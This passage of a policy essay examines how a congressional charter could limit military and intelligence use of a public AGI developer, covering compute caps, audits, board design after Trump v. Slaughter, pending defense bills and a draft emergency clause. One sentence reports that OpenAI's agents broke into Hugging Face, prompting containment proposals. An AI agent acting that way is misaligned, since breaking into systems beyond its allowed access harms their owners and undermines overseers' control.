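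The charter could cap how much work military and intelligence agencies may buy from the developer. Congress has set a similar cap in annual defense spending laws, which have limited how many staff-years the Pentagon may buy from the nonprofit research centers it sponsors, including some run by RAND and MITRE. It did so partly to protect commercial competitors. But these limits have exempted work funded by intelligence programs, and a similar exemption in an AI charter would let the NSA buy without limit.

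The charter would also have to cover indirect purchases, in which a civilian agency orders the work and passes it on to a security customer. Counting work by its final user would include these purchases. A workable rule might be to count a whole training run as security work if a security customer set any of its requirements, which would at least give the developer a reason to refuse small changes requested by such customers.

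### Accounts and inspectors

A cap does little if nobody outside can check whether the developer obeys it. The government has published the total of its main intelligence budget every year since 2007, so it could presumably publish the military share of a developer's compute without revealing particular projects. But under an accounting standard adopted in 2018, federal bodies may alter their public financial statements to hide classified activities. A charter would need to prohibit such alterations to the compute figure.

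Someone with a security clearance would also have to check the figure. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose cleared members review counterterrorism programs, is a mixed precedent. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's mass collection of telephone records lacked a sound legal basis and had done little to stop terrorism. Congress ended the program the next year. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

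GAO would be harder for a president to disable, because it belongs to Congress and the president cannot remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions, so GAO could audit the developer and publish its findings but could not halt a training run. Agencies could also withhold classified records, and GAO would then have to argue for access.

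The developer's own researchers would often be the first to know of a shift toward military or intelligence work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative who speaks for employees so they can stay anonymous. She also suggests legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Under present law, a whistleblower may have to show a "substantial and specific danger", which is difficult when the danger is a model's possible future behavior.

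### Directors after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies, including the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority overruled a 1935 precedent, and the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will.

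The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", for example by issuing rules for companies or suing them. A chartered developer might seek an exception by arguing that it only builds models and does none of this, though it could not make that argument if it also licensed its competitors. But the Court declined to say where executive power ends, and building systems for the armed forces seems likely to count as executive.

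In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI developer would lack. The vote was 5–4, and Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to dismiss, may stay while lower courts finish her case, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports.

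Congress can still set procedures. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and quorums, the minimum number of members who must be present for a board to act. Quorum rules need care because a president may be able to prevent a quorum by dismissing directors. In 2025 Trump dismissed several directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and its board could not make major decisions for months. If an AI developer's chief executive could take on military work without the board's approval, a president who wanted that work done could benefit from leaving the board unable to act.

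A charter could instead require five yes votes on a seven-seat board, even when some seats are vacant, before the military share could rise. Dismissing directors would then make approval harder. The president could not normally fill the seats with temporary appointees, because the law on federal vacancies excludes boards of this kind. He could still win approval by nominating loyal directors, if the Senate confirmed them.

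### Could the developer sue?

Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court because it is a private company. A chartered developer might not be able to, and the leading case comes from a dispute over a billboard. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had rejected a display by the artist Michael Lebron because it was political. He argued that this violated his First Amendment rights, but an appeals court noted that Congress had declared Amtrak not to be a government body. In Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), eight of the nine justices sided with Lebron. A corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if:

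- the government created it by special law;
- it exists to further governmental objectives;
- the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Congress's label for a corporation still determines matters within Congress's control, such as whether the laws on agency procedure apply. It cannot determine citizens' constitutional rights, because otherwise the government could escape the Constitution by setting up a corporation.

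A federally chartered AGI developer whose directors the president appointed would almost certainly pass this test. It would then owe its users constitutional duties and could not, for example, deny a newspaper access for criticizing the president. The justices did not decide whether such a corporation can sue the government. But it could hardly win on free-speech grounds, as Anthropic did in California, because a part of the government generally has no free-speech rights against the rest of it.

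The developer might still argue in court that an order broke its charter. The Justice Department usually represents federal bodies in court and would be very unlikely to sue the Pentagon on the developer's behalf, so Congress would have to let the developer use its own lawyers. The Tennessee Valley Authority can use its own, and in 2002 a federal appeals court let it contest an order from the Environmental Protection Agency. Since *Slaughter*, however, a president could probably dismiss the directors who brought the suit.

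Congress could keep the developer from meeting the *Lebron* test by letting the government appoint only a minority of the board. When it created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it had the president appoint three of the 15 directors. A developer built this way could probably sue, but its other directors would answer to shareholders, who might welcome military contracts. It may be better to let others sue. A hospital that lost computing time because the developer broke its charter would have a concrete injury to show a judge.

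### Limits on use in current law and bills

Congress can also restrict the agencies that buy the model, whoever builds it. So far it has mostly asked the Pentagon for frameworks and reports. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense policy act for fiscal 2026. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving its own directive on autonomous weapons. Section 1533 requires it to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The definition of "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The act also requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and effectiveness of its AI, according to Lawfare.

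The directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it, and in June Trump ordered an update within 90 days. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would effectively override that order by putting human oversight into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the amendment in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense policy act, which it approved 18–9.

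Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the Pentagon record failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it could help choose the targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and a government can use such cuts to weaken a safeguard it dislikes.

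Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Most of the committee's language comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). Its text has several gaps:

- The surveillance ban applies when there is no warrant, but it exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". That might still allow the combining of lawfully bought records that worried Anthropic.
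- The bans bind the secretary of defense. That covers the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not the CIA or the FBI.
- Each safety review is valid for three years and also covers "substantially similar" versions. AI developers release many models in three years.
- A weapon that no human continuously monitors can escape the review rules if the secretary finds it safer than the alternatives and no defense committee objects within 30 days. The Supreme Court struck down vetoes by a single chamber of Congress in 1983, so a committee's objection probably could not bind him.

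Even an exempt weapon could not use lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment. But that phrase has never had a clear definition, and the Pentagon would apply it under the bill.

Other lawmakers have proposed stricter rules. A bipartisan bill would, for five years, require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source other than AI, except in missile defense (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defense act would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Senate committee would also limit the Pentagon's purchases of company shares and create a board to oversee them (Williams, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, 2026).

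None of this was close to final in the autumn. An attempt to start debate in the full Senate failed 50–46 on July 14, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the whole House had passed with one that had only passed committee in the Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add strong limits.

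The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier developers, would do little about military pressure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require the largest developers to give licensed outside assessors access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A charter could usefully require such assessors too. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity", which might put much military use outside the assessors' work. Kelley reported in August that one sponsor also wanted rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

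### Why Congress may not be enough

Congress would have to enforce most of these provisions, and it may want the same thing as the military, as the leaders of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. They had ordinary political reasons, since voters were more likely to punish a senator for a shortage of bombs than of isotopes, and secrecy kept most other members of Congress from questioning the committee's judgment.

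The committee did not always favor the military. In 1956 two of its Democrats, Albert Gore Sr. and Chet Holifield, tried to make the Commission build civilian power reactors faster than it wanted to. Their bill passed the Senate but failed in the House. By then atomic power had political supporters, which it had lacked in 1947.

Congress could make this kind of disagreement more likely by dividing oversight of the developer. The science and commerce committees might control its charter and basic budget, while the armed services committees handled only military contracts. The Senate draft shows that the armed services committees can also set limits, although the Coons–Reed bill opens by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of AI as far as practicable.

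### The case for a free hand

The strongest objection to all these provisions is that an elected government should be able to decide what a public developer does. A board of technical experts does not answer to voters, and a charter written in a calm year may be badly wrong in a crisis. In February 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars so that factories could make tanks and aircraft, and few people now think a charter should have prevented this. If hackers were shutting down the power grid, a rule that kept 80% of the best computers away from the defenders would be hard to justify.

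Sitaraman and Pascal give some support to this view. They want public models to serve both national security and the public interest, and they want the government to hire enough experts to judge what private companies sell it. Splitting the work between two bodies would also divide those experts between them.

The objection is persuasive against a permanent ban on defense work, but less persuasive against time limits and public records. Congress is elected too, so a limit that it can lift by an ordinary vote does not reduce voters' control. A president who has to explain an emergency to Congress can still respond to it.

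### An emergency clause, tested on 1949–1950

Time limits work best when a power expires unless it is renewed. Under the National Emergencies Act, ending an emergency early requires Congress to pass a law, which the president can veto. Both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the measure and the House failed to override the veto. By contrast, several surveillance powers from the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not agree to renew them.

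Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order restrictions on a dangerous model for 90 days and could renew the order only after making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Courts could review the order, but the secretary could keep renewing it without a vote in Congress.

A charter could put the burden on those who want the emergency to continue. The percentages in this draft are only illustrative:

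1. Security customers may use no more than 20% of the developer's compute in any month. The developer must reserve at least 15% for safety research and testing.
2. In an emergency, the president may raise the first limit to as much as 60% by a signed order, and must publish the new limit within seven days.
3. The order ends after 90 days. Only an act of Congress may extend or repeat it, for up to a year at a time.
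4. No order under this or any other law may reduce the safety reserve or excuse a required safety test.
5. The developer must publish the security customers' share every month, and GAO must check it.
6. A customer or employee whom a breach of this clause harms may sue in federal court.

The words "any other law" are meant to keep a DX-rated order from taking the safety reserve. A president who ignored the clause would be in a weak legal position because Congress would have forbidden the action. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though Congress had merely failed to authorize the seizure.

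The Atomic Energy Commission was already far above a 20% limit in 1949. A fair test would assume that the clause covered fissionable material instead of compute, and that Congress set the limit at the military's share at the time.

| Event | Effect of the clause | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb, January 31, 1950 | None, because tritium would displace plutonium for other bombs and the military share would stay the same | The work goes ahead |
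| The Commission decides to build two more reactors, May 1950 | None until the reactors start running in 1953 | The government spends the money before the limit applies |
| The Korean War begins, June 25, 1950 | An order issued that day would end on September 23 | Congress extends it |

The clause would not have stopped any of these. Congress passed the Defense Production Act on September 8, 1950, and was very unlikely to have refused to extend an order about bombs that same month. The second row shows a flaw in the draft. A customer could pay for a large new data center, and the new capacity would not count against the limit until the machines were running. Congress could fix this by counting new capacity from the day the developer agrees to build it.

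Publishing the monthly share would also have been difficult. Soviet analysts who knew roughly how much plutonium the United States made could have used the figure to estimate the number of bombs, so Truman would have had a good reason to ask Congress to suspend the publication requirement. The equivalent share of an AI developer's compute would reveal much less about any particular weapon.

The reserve would have held up better, because the government could have spared it even during the war. The clause as a whole would have mattered more in April 1947, when, in peacetime, Truman secretly limited civilian use of fissionable material. He would have had to publish the new limit within a week and get a law through Congress by July 15. Congress might well have agreed, but physicists who needed plutonium for their experiments would have had three months to argue against the limit.
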